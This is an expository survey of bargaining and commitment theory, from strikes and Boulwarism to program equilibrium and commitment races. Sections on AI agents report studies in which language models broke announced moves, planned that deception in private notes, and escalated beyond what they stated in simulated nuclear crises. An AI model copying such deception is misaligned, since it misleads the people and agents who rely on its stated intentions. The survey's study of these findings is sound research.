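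If the firm can see that the union has already committed, it gains nothing by committing too. But when the order of moves is visible, each side races to commit first, before it knows what the other can accept. If the union hurries to commit to 80 and then learns that the firm can get 25 without a contract, no deal is possible, because the union's demand leaves the firm with less than 25. Fast communication doesn't prevent simultaneous commitments, because the principals may have fixed their agents' demands before the agents make contact.

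The damage also depends on how much a committed side can take. Breakdown in the symmetric equilibrium is at most 4% if a committed side can take only 60, and at most 64% if it can take 90.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, study irrevocable commitments that cost a little to make. If one side has committed to taking 50 out of 100, the other can get the remaining 50 without committing. Committing to a modest demand is therefore not worth the cost, and a side that commits demands everything. In two of the equilibria, one side commits and takes the whole surplus. In the only symmetric equilibrium, the talks will probably fail. If a commitment costs 1 out of 100 and two uncommitted sides would split equally, each side commits 98% of the time and 96% of negotiations fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship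 in which one side has authority over the other.

In a 2008 model, as Dutta describes it, both sides still demand as much as possible even though their attempts to commit can fail. A side facing a demand for everything has nothing to lose by demanding everything too. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, breakdown has probability q², even when q is close to 1, so more reliable commitment always makes breakdown more likely.

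### If backing down is possible at a price

These results depend on commitments that either hold completely or fail by chance. Dutta objects that it is unclear why a device would force a negotiator to back down with some fixed probability, whatever the other side did. More often, a negotiator can back down but faces a penalty, which it weighs against the offer. A larger demand can therefore make the other side less willing to back down. Suppose the firm and the union are dividing 100, and the firm would lose 30 by backing down. If the union demands 60, the firm can accept 40 and keep 10 after the penalty. If the union demands 80, accepting would leave the firm 10 worse off than no deal, so it refuses.

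This effect can eliminate breakdown when Dutta lets the cost of retreat take any value in a range. Breakdown disappears if both sides face the same uncertain cost and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. It also disappears if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two fully informed sides that make new demands each round and face a cost of conceding that grows with the amount conceded. Dutta assumes that bargainers who know each other well will abandon a plan if both prefer another available one. Under this assumption, they agree at once, on terms that depend on each side's patience and cost of conceding. Without it, they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time, which delays agreement.

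Commitments can also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that lapse at random, after which a negotiator can make a new one. The result is a war of attrition, which wastes time but needn't end in permanent failure. If each side's commitment has a one-in-ten chance of lapsing in any week, the first lapse comes after about five weeks on average.

When more than two parties negotiate, the voting rule affects whether committing to demands in advance leads to waste. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines players who declare beforehand that they will reject any share below some minimum. If everyone has to agree, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if there are few players and their declarations are likely to bind. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others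 can leave out anyone who asks for too much.

The design of a commitment device therefore matters as much as its reliability. An agent bound by code that rejects every offer below 65 either gets at least 65 or makes no deal. An agent that would lose a moderate deposit by giving in can still choose to when holding out would be worse, so its opponent has a reason to leave it something.

### What people do when they can commit

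People in laboratory experiments have been much less greedy than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide €12. A proposer suggested a division, and a responder set the smallest amount she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In a second version, responders could first commit irrevocably to a minimum. In a third, both people could do so at the same time.

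A selfish responder with this power should demand €10, which leaves the proposer no better off than a breakdown would. Responders committed to only about half of the €12. When both people could commit, responders kept even closer to half, and proposers also committed to half, although in theory they had nothing to gain by it. In later rounds, pairs lost almost no money in either version with commitment, while pairs without it continued to lose a significant amount. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best.

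An equal split of €12 is also an obvious agreement, and people do worse when there are two obvious agreements. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, typically $20 for one person and $5 for the other. An equal split of the tickets seemed fair, but so did 20 for the first person and 80 for the second, which gave them equal expected winnings. The pairs could exchange messages and offers freely until a deadline, and they got nothing if they hadn't agreed by then.

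Between 8% and 33% of these negotiations failed. Failure was most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or when they weren't sure what the other knew. None of the negotiators had a commitment device, but two people who insist on different standards until the deadline lose the money, as they would if they had bound themselves to incompatible demands.

### General Electric and "Boulwarism"

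The best-known case of commitment in labour relations is General Electric's take-it-or-leave-it bargaining. It became known as Boulwarism after Lemuel Boulware, who took charge of the company's labour relations after a damaging strike in 1946. The company researched what its employees wanted, made a single offer that it described as fair and complete, and promoted it directly to the workers. It said it would change the offer if the union produced new facts, but not because of a strike. In October 1960, the International Union of Electrical Workers struck for three weeks and then accepted roughly what the company had offered.

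The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1964 that General Electric had failed to bargain in good faith in 1960, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 28 October 1969. The court objected that the company had combined its take-it-or-leave-it methods with so much publicity about its own firmness that it could no longer change its position. This use of publicity is very close to Schelling's description of a public pledge. The court did not forbid employers to make firm offers.

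Well over 100,000 of the company's workers had gone on strike the day before the ruling. This time a coalition of unions was bargaining together, including two that had been rivals for twenty years. The strike lasted about fourteen weeks, until early February 1970. General Electric raised its offer during the strike, and the final contract was better for the workers than its first proposal.

The two strikes fit the theory of commitment fairly well. In 1960 only the company had made a firm public commitment, and the union yielded after a short strike. In 1969 the unions had also staked their reputations on not giving in, and a long strike resulted. But the company eventually changed its position, so it could abandon its commitment, though at a loss. Models in which commitments can lapse or be broken at a loss therefore fit better than models in which they are irrevocable.

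Private information explains some of the same facts. The unions couldn't check whether the first offer really was complete, just as Boeing's machinists couldn't in 2024. The company may have doubted that the coalition would hold together, and it had reason to pay more once the coalition had survived several weeks without wages. Inflation of more than 5% a year was also eroding the old wage, which in Cramton and Tracy's model makes a strike more attractive to a union than a holdout. The company may also have been protecting a reputation for firmness that it expected to need in later negotiations.

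Boulware's defenders deny that his final offer was a bargaining tactic. They say he was trying to end a ritual in which companies start low so that unions can claim credit for the increase. An honest final offer and a tactical one look the same from outside. The company's later increase doesn't settle which this was, since it may have found the extra money only because the strike had become so expensive.

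### How AI agents treat stated commitments

Language models can easily state a commitment, but usually nothing makes them keep it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models use such statements. Groups of five agents played six standard games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended move to the others in turn, and then privately chose its real move. Announcing a move carried no penalty, and agents didn't have to follow through. The experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, in single-model and mixed groups, and produced about 126,000 moves.

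How often each model broke its announcements varied widely between games. GPT-5.2 broke them 96.7% of the time in a game where diners split the bill equally and each can order a cheap or an expensive meal, but only 15.3% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude never broke its announcements in the effort game, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where someone has to volunteer to accept a lower payoff. In the cases with the most broken announcements, the agents had already written the deception into their private plans more than 90% of the time.

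Some broken announcements hurt no one. Groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal, then ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each per round. Groups of GPT agents announced the cheap meal, then ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00.

In mixed groups playing the diners' game, a single Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. Llama behaved as if announcements were binding, so it ordered the cheap meal when the others announced that they would. GPT and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing and needn't be true. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, and it was wider when Llama announced last. The gaps in the other games were much smaller, because trusting an announcement in those games transfers money less directly.

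When GPT and Claude played each other, about 90% of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing that they would choose the expensive meal, which was the uncooperative option. Their trust in each other rose, but their earnings stayed at 2.00.

The agents in a second experiment bargained over shares, but they couldn't bind themselves either. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one agent negotiated road space for self-driving cars and another for cars with human drivers. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model. In each of up to five rounds, an agent stated a public demand with a message and recorded a private target with a note. They had a deal as soon as their public demands added up to no more than the whole road. Each round of delay cut a deal's value by 10%. If they never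 agreed, the rules divided the road in proportion to traffic.

The researchers ran 1,080 negotiations with different traffic levels, instructions and background knowledge, and 69.4% ended in agreement. Agents told to be fair generally agreed more often than pairs told to be aggressive. The same small model then sorted every message into one of six attitudes, including pushing, dismissing and threatening.

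The clearest pattern was escalation, in which one agent pushed or dismissed the other, which then raised its demand. This happened at least once in all 330 failed negotiations but in only 2.7% of successful ones. An agent acknowledged the other's argument or evidence in 49.5% of successes and 19.7% of failures. The harshness of agents' messages mattered less than what they demanded. In successful negotiations, agents more often lowered their demands after a push, even if their messages stayed confrontational. An agent's private note and public message had the same attitude in only 44.5% of turns, although the private and public demands were often identical.

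These figures are weaker evidence about the causes of breakdown than they seem. Failed talks always ran for five rounds, which gave escalation more chances to occur, and raising incompatible demands makes them harder to reconcile almost by definition. The rules also discounted a fifth-round deal and the fallback division equally, so by the last round the two sides together had nothing to gain from agreeing. An agent that raises its demand clearly hadn't committed to the previous one, so these breakdowns don't resemble Schelling's crossing letters.

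With real commitment devices, the most damaging mistake might be the opposite of Llama's. GPT-5.2 and Claude ignored announcements that they had good reason to ignore. An agent with the same habit could keep waiting for a concession from an opponent whose code really does reject everything below 80.

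## Reputation and the value of future negotiations

A negotiator that can't bind itself may still win a concession if the other side believes it will never give way. Game theorists model this belief with the obstinate type, a bargainer who never accepts less than a fixed demand. A negotiator has a reputation for toughness when others think it may be this type.

A union with a binding commitment, such as a large deposit it would lose by settling for less than 65, will hold out whatever the firm thinks of its character. If the union has only a reputation for holding out, it could accept 60 and lose nothing but that reputation. It builds the reputation by refusing offers it would otherwise do better to accept, which makes sense only if the refusals bring better terms later.

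Hicks thought that some strikes happen for this reason. "Weapons grow rusty if unused," he wrote, in a passage that Chun and colleagues quote. A union that never strikes may forget how to organise a strike, and employers may stop fearing one. Able leaders would therefore call a strike now and then, even if they expected to gain little from it.

Suppose a strike costs a union 8 more than it wins this year but raises its members' pay by 2 in every later year. If the union values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the later gains are worth 18 today, so the strike is worthwhile. At 50%, they are worth only 2, and it isn't. Both sides would still do better if the firm granted the higher pay without a strike, but a weak union would ask for it too, and the firm can't tell a weak union from a strong one. Reputation therefore depends on private information about how the bargainer will behave,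 not about how much money it has.

### How a small doubt deters opponents

David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt of this kind can have a large effect. They started from a puzzle Reinhard Selten had published four years earlier. Suppose a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in one town after another a rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the customers or start a price war, which would hurt the chain more. A rival gains as much from sharing as it would lose in a price war, so it opens unless it thinks a price war is more likely than not.

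In the last of the twenty towns, the chain has no later rival to deter, so it shares the market. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town can't keep the last rival out, and the chain shares the market there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Every rival therefore opens and the chain never fights, although real companies in this position often do fight.

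Kreps and Wilson answered this by adding a small chance, say 5%, that the chain is tough, meaning that it likes price wars. An ordinary chain that shares once then reveals that it is ordinary, and every later rival will open. With one town left, a rival stays out only if it thinks the chance of a tough chain is above 50%. With two left, 25% is enough, because an ordinary chain will sometimes fight in the first of them to pass for a tough one. The required chance halves with each additional town, and is about 3% with five left. If keeping a rival out is worth more to the chain than a price war costs, a 5% chance keeps rivals out of the first 16 towns without a fight.

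In this example, reputation mostly prevents conflict, because only the chain has a reputation to build. Labour disputes are less peaceful because both the union and the firm can pretend to be tough.

### Unions that imitate tough unions

Vicente Calabuig and Gonzalo Olcina published a model of reputation strikes in 2000, the only one Chun and colleagues know of. In the model, a tough union strikes unless the firm settles for the least it would accept, and a tough firm makes the same demand of the union. Ordinary unions and firms accept anything better than their own minimum.

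A firm that doesn't know whether a union is tough or ordinary makes a low offer as a test. If the union strikes, the firm thinks it more likely to be tough, and once convinced, the firm concedes everything from then on. Ordinary unions therefore have a reason to strike as well. Even when tough unions are very rare, this imitation can cause strikes in several successive negotiations at the start of a relationship. There are more strikes when the two sides care more about the future. Eventually, either one side gives in and reveals that it was ordinary, or its opponent accepts that it is tough, and the strikes stop for good.

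Chun and colleagues object that real strikes don't stop for good. In France, for example, they recur, and a typical union doesn't have all its disputes in its first years. A reputation lasts forever in the model because a union's type never changes. New leaders would change the type, so the model might fit better if strikes clustered after a change of union president or chief executive. Chun and colleagues would prefer a model closer to Hicks's remark, in which a reputation fades and the union has to strike occasionally to renew it.

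Card's Canadian data, however, don't support the idea of renewal. Card found that a strike during one contract made a strike over the next one more likely, but if the first strike had restored the union's reputation, it should have made another less likely. Repeated strikes early in a relationship would fit Calabuig and Olcina's model, but a grudge would also explain them.

### A contest between two reputations

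*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) presents the standard model of a contest in which either side may be obstinate. Two bargainers divide a sum of 1, and each first states a demand. An obstinate bargainer has one fixed demand and never accepts less, while an ordinary one chooses an obstinate type to imitate. If the demands add up to more than 1, each side waits for the other to give in.

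Neither side offers a compromise. An obstinate bargainer never would, so a bargainer that suggests splitting the difference shows that it is ordinary, while its opponent may still be obstinate. Abreu and Gul prove that if both sides can make offers frequently, the bargainer that has shown itself to be ordinary gives in almost at once, regardless of the details of who makes offers when. The two sides are therefore in a war of attrition like the one over hidden costs of waiting, except that each now knows the other's costs and is unsure only whether the other will ever yield.

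Let the demands be a and b. The side that demands a gives in at the rate

r(1 − a) / (a + b − 1),

where r is the other side's discount rate. To see why, consider the other side's choice. It could accept 1 − a now, so each period of waiting costs it r(1 − a) in lost interest. If its opponent gives in, it gets b instead of 1 − a, which is a gain of a + b − 1. The formula gives the rate at which the expected gain from waiting exactly covers the cost. At a higher rate the other side would never give in, and at a lower rate it would give in immediately.

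Now suppose both sides demand 0.6, both discount the future at 10% a period, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate. Waiting costs 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a period, and a concession by the other side is worth 0.2, so each side gives in at a rate of 0.2 per period. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate:

| Periods since the demands | Chance that neither side has given in | Chance that a side still holding out is obstinate |
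|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 11% |
| 8 | 4% | 25% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 55% |
| 15 | 0.25% | 100% |

The contest can last about 15 periods (−ln(0.05)/0.2). By then, every ordinary bargainer has given in, and the only pairs left are those in which both sides are obstinate. Half of all contests end within two periods.

An ordinary bargainer expects 0.4 from this contest, the same as it would get by giving in at the start. Together the two expect 0.8, so delay destroys a fifth of what they had to divide. An equal split on the first day would give each of them 0.5, but a bargainer that proposes one reveals that it is ordinary and ends up with 0.4.

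Standard wars of attrition have infinitely many equilibria, but this one has only one because of the obstinate types. If neither side gives in, both must become certain at the same moment that the other is obstinate. If the firm became certain a week before the union did, an ordinary firm would have no reason to keep waiting and would give in then. An ordinary union would anticipate this and stop giving in shortly before, so the firm could not have become certain by then that the union was obstinate.

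When one side has the stronger reputation, the other often has to give in at the start to make up the difference. If the firm thinks the union has a 5% chance of being obstinate, while the union thinks the firm has a 1% chance, the firm gives in immediately 80% of the time. The union then expects 0.56 of the total and the firm 0.40, so 4% is lost, which is one-fifth of the loss when both reputations are equally strong.

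A modest demand also helps, because it makes the other side more likely to give in at once. If the union demands 0.5 and the firm 0.6, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, the firm gives in at once 45% of the time. If that chance is 0.1% for each, the firm does so 75% of the time. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinate types become rare. If the bargainers also have many different demands to choose from, they divide the sum according to their patience. Two equally patient sides get half each, and one that discounts the future at half the other's rate gets two thirds.

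This result depends on being able to undercut the other side's demand. If 0.6 is the only demand that anyone would believe, perhaps because both sides have precedents for it, the loss is still a fifth, however rare obstinate types are.

The prediction about shares is also fragile. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) lets obstinate types choose their opening demand, though they still never lower it. When such types are rare, an ordinary bargainer can end up with any feasible share. Abreu and Gul's model therefore explains convincingly why ordinary bargainers hold out, but predicts their shares much less reliably.

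People imitate obstinate bargainers in laboratory experiments. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's game as a series of experiments and added obstinate types of their own design. Some subjects copied the demands of these types, as the theory predicts, and others opened by asking only for what an obstinate opponent would leave them. But subjects also made aggressive demands too often and held out longer than they should have. If people do the same outside the laboratory, trying to build a reputation for obstinacy wastes more than the model predicts.

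The experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about strikes. Embrey and colleagues introduced the obstinate types themselves, whereas an employer has to guess whether any obstinate unions exist and what they would demand.

### Why a longer future can make conflict more likely

Caring about the future makes reputation strikes more likely, which is the opposite of what the theory of repeated games usually predicts. In that theory, patient players find it easier to cooperate because a side that exploits its partner today can expect punishment tomorrow. But this assumes that the players face the same game every time, and a strike can change the next game, for instance by ruining the union.

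In a model by Chun and colleagues, this causes strikes even if neither side has private information. Each year, a union and a firm bargain over a fixed sum. Beforehand, both spend money to prepare for a possible strike. The union rallies its members and pays lawyers, and the firm builds up inventory. If there is a strike, the union wins with probability λ. If it loses, it dissolves, and from then on the firm keeps the whole sum every year and doesn't have to prepare for strikes.

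Let C be the cost of a strike to each side, e the two sides' combined spending on preparations each year, and δ the value today of 1 next year, which measures patience. The two sides can settle peacefully only if

2C ≥ δ(1 − λ)e / (1 − δ).

The left side is their combined cost from a strike. The right side is their average saving from it, which is the chance that the union dissolves multiplied by the present value of all the preparations they would then avoid.

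Suppose a strike costs each side 5, preparations cost 4 a year in total, and the union has an even chance of winning. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, never preparing again is worth 36 today. An even chance of that is worth 18, more than the strike's total cost of 10, so the two sides can't settle. If δ is 0.5, never preparing again is worth only 4 and an even chance of it only 2, so they settle.

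The saving leads the firm to demand terms the union won't accept. If the two sides divide 100 a year and split the cost of preparations equally, the firm with δ at 0.9 would insist on about 92 to give up its chance of destroying the union. The union would rather fight than accept the remaining 8. If the union is strong enough to win nine strikes in ten, the expected saving falls to 3.6, and the two sides can settle again.

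Both sides would gain if they stopped preparing, but preparations are hard to observe, so neither can trust the other's promise to stop. A binding contract that fixed the division for all future years would solve this commitment problem by leaving them nothing to prepare for, and they would save the 4 a year without having to fight first. An ordinary contract isn't enough, because it soon expires and the two sides argue about what its clauses mean for as long as it lasts. AI agents that could bind their principals for decades, in terms too precise to dispute, would remove this cause of strikes.

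Nobody has yet tested this model against data. Chun and colleagues say the result holds even if a defeated union survives, as long as losing one strike lowers its chances in the next. They point to President Reagan's dismissal of the air-traffic controllers, after which many other employers tried to break their own unions. The case shows that one strike can shift power for years, but it doesn't show that either side fought to bring about that shift.

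### One party facing many counterparts

A union may also learn about its employer by watching other negotiations. Kuhn and Gu (1999), in *Learning in Sequential Wage Negotiations*, consider industries in which each firm bargains with its own union and the firms' profits tend to rise and fall together. A union that sees another firm in its industry settle for a low wage after a long strike can infer that its own firm's profits are probably low too. Unions that bargain later should therefore strike less often than those that bargain first, and Kuhn and Gu found considerable support for this in a long series of Canadian contracts.

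Learning from others can also explain holdouts. In Cramton and Tracy's model, a holdout is a cheaper way than a strike for a firm to show that it is poor. Gu and Kuhn's *A Theory of Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1998) instead treats a holdout as a way for a union to wait and see what other unions get. The theory predicts that holdouts last longer when more union-firm pairs in an industry are negotiating at once, that they tend to end together, and that holdouts ending later lead to fewer strikes.

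In a laboratory test of Kuhn and Gu's theory, *Learning from Strike* also found that people who saw the results of others' earlier negotiations adjusted their claims, which made strikes rarer. But when people cared about fairness, seeing the results without knowing how the others had reached them wasn't enough to guarantee better outcomes for both sides.

In the models so far, each firm and union negotiates only once. A union that faces all the firms in turn knows that the second firm is watching how it treats the first. This gives it a reason to demand more from the first firm and risk a strike, which will show the other firms that it is tough. The same applies to a firm that faces several unions. Chun and colleagues report that models of this kind, including those by Kuhn and Gu and by Calabuig and Olcina, generally predict more strikes than models in which separate pairs bargain independently.

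The prediction leaves out an advantage of bargaining with every firm in an industry. An industry-wide union can impose the same wage on all of them, so no firm needs to fear that a rival will pay less and undercut its prices. Firms can then pass part of the raise on to their customers, so they have less reason to resist it. According to Chun and colleagues, this happened in the American coal and garment industries in the 1930s.

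### Words and actions in simulated nuclear crises

The best recent evidence on how language models handle reputation comes from simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns, and each model played one of the games against a copy of itself. In each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own move and chose its real move, which could differ from the one it announced. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

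Both sides chose their moves at the same time, so an announcement could not influence the opponent's move in that turn. It could only affect later turns, by shaping the announcer's reputation. The simulation gave the models a memory of past moves that faded over time, except for the worst cases of an opponent breaking its word.

Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time overall. The rate was 72% to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. Claude's consistency varied with the level of conflict. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lower levels, but it went further than announced in 70% of cases in the middle range and 60% at the highest levels.

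Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it when they are high. That may be right, but the reasoning he quotes from Claude shows only that it escalated because it was losing territory and feared looking weak. It doesn't show that Claude had told the truth earlier in order to deceive later.

GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint hurt it. In games without a deadline, it usually announced moderate moves and made them, and its opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond in kind. It lost all four such games against other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of those, it threatened a major escalation on turn 18 and then did little. On turn 19, Gemini expected a conventional attack, citing the gaps between GPT-5.2's words and actions. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead, and a rule that randomly made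 some moves more extreme turned the campaign into all-out war.

Repeated negotiations between AI agents partly resemble Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model, in which a store faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns and stops protecting its reputation when few towns are left. A reputation is worth less as fewer negotiations remain, so an opponent's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do in the last one.

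The random rule made reputations less accurate because it sometimes caused a side to make an aggressive move it had not intended. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident, and to its opponent the move looked deliberate.

Toughness rarely made opponents back down. They de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves that Payne could follow up. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. In Abreu and Gul's terms, every model behaved like an obstinate type. But the instructions encouraged this by describing one of the leaders as tolerant of risk and, in some scenarios, including warnings that backing down would drive away allies or that the opportunity might never return. A model bargaining over a discount gets no such warnings and may give in far more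 easily, as most of the language models in the trading experiments did.

Payne also concludes that credibility on both sides speeds up conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear threats or weapons by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible, and their game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats. With only one game per pair, played in different scenarios, these results suggest at most that credible threats speed up conflict and credible promises of restraint slow it down.

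### Copies of one model with a shared reputation

A company that uses the same AI agent for thousands of negotiations is like the union that bargains with every firm in turn. Suppose a sale would bring in 20, but the customer will walk away without a discount of 5. A human seller would give the discount and keep 15. But if 1,000 later customers would hear of it and ask for the same, the concession could cost the company 5,000. Its agent should refuse, even though this leaves both sides worse off in this negotiation.

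Later customers may learn that an agent refused to concede, depending on what records they can see. A union's reputation spreads through newspapers and gossip, while agents could search the full text of earlier negotiations in seconds. An agent could then establish a reputation with one public refusal instead of many, so there would be fewer fights. The same records make each concession more damaging, because later customers can see it and expect the same. If the terms stay secret, an agent can concede without creating that expectation.

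A counterpart may not need the records. If it can buy access to the same model, it can run a thousand test negotiations and count how often the model gives in. A company could try to limit what these tests reveal by keeping its agent's instructions secret, since the same model may behave differently when told never to go below 65. The counterpart would then know how often the model gives in generally, but not how often the company's agent does.

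If agents could show each other their code, one programmed to reject every offer below 65 would have reason to show it. By the unravelling argument, others would then infer that an agent that kept its code closed had no such commitment. Agents would no longer fight wars of attrition over reputation, but they would race to commit first instead. It will be some time before agents built on large language models can prove their commitments this way, because their weights are still so hard to read.

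Hicks's remark about rust applies to an AI agent's reputation but not to its ability to refuse an offer, which doesn't fade through lack of practice. The agent has no strike fund to run down and no members who might lose heart. Its reputation can become outdated, most obviously when its developer replaces the model. Counterparts may then test the new version with low offers, and the new version may refuse good deals to show that it is tough. In Calabuig and Olcina's model, strikes come at the start of a relationship, and each new release could amount to a new start.

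A new version of a model resets its reputation only to the extent that it behaves differently from the old one. An earlier tournament that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this hurt it, and Anthropic's adapted to its opponent. Payne sees similar characters in the newer models that played his nuclear crises, so a counterpart would be right to carry over some of what it knew about the previous version. But the same version of GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game and won most of those with a deadline, so even an accurate reputation may stop predicting behavior once circumstances change.

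## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

An opponent that can read an agent's code doesn't have to judge the agent by its reputation, and it can make its own commitment depend on what it reads. Such a conditional commitment is as binding as a vow never to accept less than 65, but what it requires depends on what the other side has committed to.

People already make simple conditional commitments. A contract binds each party on condition that the other is bound too. A shop that promises to match its competitors' prices commits to a rule rather than a price. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, if all the sellers in a market make that promise, each does best by charging the monopoly price, presumably because a price cut no longer wins customers from the others.

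An AI agent could go further and bind itself to a program, its full decision procedure, which may take the other agent's program as input. The firm's program might offer 60 to a union whose program would accept 60 from any firm, and refuse to deal with a union whose program accepts nothing below 80. Binding to programs seems to remove the danger in Schelling's crossing letters, because neither side has to fix a final demand before it knows the other's. It works well when both sides want the same outcome and only distrust each other, but much less well when they want different outcomes.

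### Programs that read each other

Suppose two programmers each decide whether to share their spare disk space with the other. If both share, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one shares, the other gains 5 and the sharer gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both refuse and gain 1 instead of 3.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used a disk-space example like this one and let the players submit programs instead of choices. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other as a text file. Suppose both players submit a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. Each then gets 3. A player who switches to any other program is refused and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, and the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they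 meet only once, with no court to enforce a promise and no later chance to punish a betrayal.

The program is fragile, because one extra space in the other text makes it refuse. A sturdier program could simulate its opponent and copy what the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, discuss a solution where the program occasionally shares without running a simulation. If it does so 5% of the time, a chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average, and every earlier program in the chain copies the one that shared. This works even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret. With three players, however, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

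A program can also look for a proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a program that shares if it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that its opponent will share with it, and otherwise refuses. When two copies meet, each shares only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows what they do. Roughly, if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then one can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that the program shares with its copy would make it share, because it is written to share when it finds such a proof. The proof therefore exists, and if the maximum length is large enough, both copies find it and share.

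Two conditional programs that each look reasonable can still produce a lopsided result. Duclaux and colleagues matched the cautious program against a trusting one, which shares unless it finds a proof that its opponent will refuse. Swapping "share" and "refuse" turns either program into the other, so by symmetry they must do opposite things. The cautious program never shares without proof that it will get something back, so it must be the one that refuses, while the trusting program shares and gets nothing. The outcome of this match had been an open problem since 2022, and the computer-checked proof holds for every maximum length.

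### Why readable programs leave the division open

Tennenholtz's second theorem applies beyond the prisoner's dilemma. It shows that any outcome can be a program equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself when the others try to minimize its payoff. The players all submit the same program, which specifies the outcome. Each copy plays its part if the submitted texts are identical, and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one.

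In the wage example from the beginning, the worst either side can do to the other is to refuse every contract. So there is a program equilibrium in which the workers get 45, another in which they get 75, and one for every other division in the bargaining range. The theorem doesn't determine which of these the two sides will reach. If the union submits a program that specifies 75 and the firm submits one that specifies 45, the texts don't match, so both programs carry out the punishment and refuse every contract.

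In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni complains that people often confuse bargaining problems with prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on the outcome they would choose if they could trust each other, and conditional commitments provide that trust. In bargaining, each player may insist on a different outcome, even though both would prefer either outcome to conflict.

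### The race to commit first

An agent that wants its preferred division has a reason to commit before its opponent does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose every action by its expected consequences. They threaten anyone likely to give in, and give in to any threat that is already credible. Among such agents, whoever commits first controls what the others do, so each wants to commit as soon as possible. If two of them commit before either has heard from the other, they may be stuck with incompatible demands.

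Suppose two agents have 100 to divide. Each picks a random moment within ten hours to lock in a demand for 60. If it has learned by then that the other has already done so, it accepts 40 instead. News of a commitment takes an hour to arrive, so the agents make incompatible demands if their chosen moments are less than an hour apart, which happens with probability 1 − (9/10)², or 19%.

| Period in which both would commit | Delay before the news arrives | Chance of a clash | Average for each agent |
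|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 19% | 40.5 |
| 10 hours | 6 minutes | 2% | 49 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 75% | 12.5 |
| 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 75% | 12.5 |

Faster communication helps a great deal if the agents keep to the same ten hours. But only the ratio of the delay to the period matters, so the benefit disappears if the agents shorten the period in proportion to the delay. Each agent also has a reason to commit sooner. If the delay is one hour and one agent commits at the start while its opponent still picks a random moment, the first agent clashes only 10% of the time and averages 54 instead of 40.5. If both commit at the start, they always clash.

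Kokotajlo points out that whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about its opponent by then, and not necessarily on which agent commits earlier in time. An agent that could predict its opponent's commitment by thinking hard may prefer not to, so that the prediction can't influence its own choice. Agents in the race therefore have an incentive to commit while they still know little.

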